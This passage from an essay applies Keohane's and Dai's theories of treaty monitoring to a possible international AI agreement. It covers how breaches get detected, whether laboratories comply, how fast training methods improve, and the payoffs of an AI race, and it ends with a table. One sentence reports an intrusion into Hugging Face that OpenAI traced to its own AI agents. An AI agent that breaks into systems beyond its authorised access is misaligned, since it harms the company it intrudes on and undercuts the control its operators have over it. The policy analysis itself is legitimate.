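Keohane says little about how an institution gets its information. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) asks why treaties monitor compliance in such different ways. The nuclear treaty relies on inspectors, while human rights bodies mostly collect governments' reports about themselves. Trade bodies act when a state complains, and campaign groups expose many breaches of environmental treaties. Dai argues that the form of monitoring depends on whether the victims of a breach can easily detect it and whether their government shares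 their interest in exposing it.

She compares such victims to fire alarms, a term from research on the US Congress. Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to complain when a government agency harms them, so it doesn't have to watch every agency itself. Trade works similarly, because an exporter notices when a foreign barrier reduces its sales, and its government usually wants to help. Victims of human rights abuses also know what has happened, but their own government is often responsible.

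Fire-alarm monitoring, which relies on affected parties to report problems, suits AI incidents quite well. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A company that has been attacked knows something is wrong and has a reason to report it, and its government will probably support it against a foreign intruder.

No one feels the harm of a secret training run while it is happening. A rival government would want to expose the run, but may learn of it only when the finished model is in use. States therefore have to pay for inspectors, as they do for nuclear material. Competing laboratories could help a little, because a company that declares its own runs would resent a competitor that conceals them, and might notice unusual hiring or chip orders. But it might also make false accusations to slow the competitor down.

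The hardest case for Dai's approach is a laboratory that endangers people in its own country while the government regards it as a national champion. Employees, journalists and campaigners may be the only people willing to speak out, and they can do so much more freely in the United States than in China. An institution that relied on them would mostly receive reports of American failings and could soon lose support in Washington.

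### Companies and the speed of change

Keohane's theory is about governments, but companies hold most of the facts about training runs. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to carry out much of an agreement, alongside export-control and intelligence agencies, and points out that each has different secrets and incentives. A government could therefore sign in good faith and still violate the agreement because a company misled it.

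Suppose a government and five laboratories under its jurisdiction each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the agreement. The probability that all six comply is 74 per cent, which exceeds the two-thirds level of trust needed in the earlier assurance example. With ten laboratories, the probability falls below that level, to 57 per cent. A rival therefore needs evidence about the laboratories as well as the government's intentions, so national record-keeping laws matter almost as much as the treaty.

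The openness of a political system also affects how credible its promises are. Keohane thinks open governments can be more convincing partners because outsiders can see how strongly officials support an agreement. By that standard, China's secrecy makes its promises less credible. But Keohane adds that an open government can send so many conflicting messages that nobody believes it can keep its word. Trump gave a fair example when he rejected global rules on AI in Shenzhen and announced "joint guardrails" the next day.

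The speed of AI progress causes a different problem. Chayes and Chayes value slow negotiations because they give governments time to explore their interests and sometimes discover new ones. They also expect officials to follow a settled rule unless there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. In AI, such evidence may arrive every few months. Governments needed six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the requirement would fall more than 700-fold in that time.

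The short test cycles that Daley proposes could begin with national or unofficial exercises before any treaty exists. This fits Keohane's expectation that institutions evolve from earlier ones, and rational design theory's prediction that uncertainty about the world favours flexible terms. But each revision reopens the negotiations, and a state that has become stronger since the previous revision may ask for more.

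### Does a decisive race leave room for an institution?

The case against an institution is that governments may value winning the AI race so much that they prefer racing to joint restraint. Suppose winning is worth 20 to a government, losing 0 and joint restraint 4. Racing with an even chance of winning is then worth 10 on average, so both sides prefer it. These payoffs do not fit the usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma, which Keohane adopts, because that definition requires joint restraint to be worth more than an even chance of exploiting the other side or being exploited. If governments see the race this way, they have no common interest in restraint. A government that thinks it is ahead will find racing even more attractive. It may still sign an agreement in order to slow its rival, then leave when it seems close to winning.

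Supporters of an institution can reply that a prize this large also makes defeat terrible. If losing is worth −20 instead of 0, an even chance of winning has an expected value of zero, and restraint is clearly better. With these payoffs, a government prefers restraint as long as it puts its own chance of winning below 60 per cent. Two evenly matched rivals with realistic views of their chances would both meet that condition. It can fail if one side is well ahead or if both are overconfident.

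The race may also endanger the winner. In the earlier case where losing is worth 0, if racing could also end in a disaster worth −20 to both sides, restraint beats an even gamble once the chance of disaster exceeds 20 per cent. A lead may not last, either. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, and stolen or copied models could erode an AI lead sooner. But an AI system, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor, which could help the leader stay ahead.

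The second case seems stronger for sharing warnings than for limiting training. Governments that are racing can still benefit from knowing that an intrusion was an accident, even if they disagree about what the winner would gain. Accepting a cap on training means giving up a possible victory, which makes sense for a government only if it takes the danger seriously or doubts that it would win. Willingness to declare large training runs depends on the same beliefs, but less heavily. Inspectors can shorten the time a cheating state has before others respond, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may turn inspectors away if they would expose too many of its other secrets.

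| Feature of the theory | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions supply information** | Yes | Chip records can test declarations |
| **Institutions make bargaining cheaper** | Yes | Shared terms serve notices, thresholds and inspections |
| **Help and discussion correct most lapses** | Yes for notices; not for limits on training | Limits may give states a strong motive to cheat |
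| **Reputation deters cheating** | In part | Hidden runs escape it |
| **Repetition sustains restraint** | In part | Declarations recur, but one run might settle the race |
| **Small numbers help** | In part | Few states and suppliers matter, but two rivals worry most about relative gains |
| **States tolerate unequal gains** | In part | It depends on whether a lead can become usable force |
| **Victims report breaches** | In part | They notice intrusions but not secret training |
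| **Institutions outlast their founding conditions** | In part | Governments first have to create one |
| **Governments control what they promise** | In part | Companies hold the chips and records |
| **Slow negotiation produces durable rules** | No | Better training methods make fixed thresholds outdated |
| **Others can retaliate after a breach** | Not if the lead is decisive | The cheat no longer needs their cooperation |
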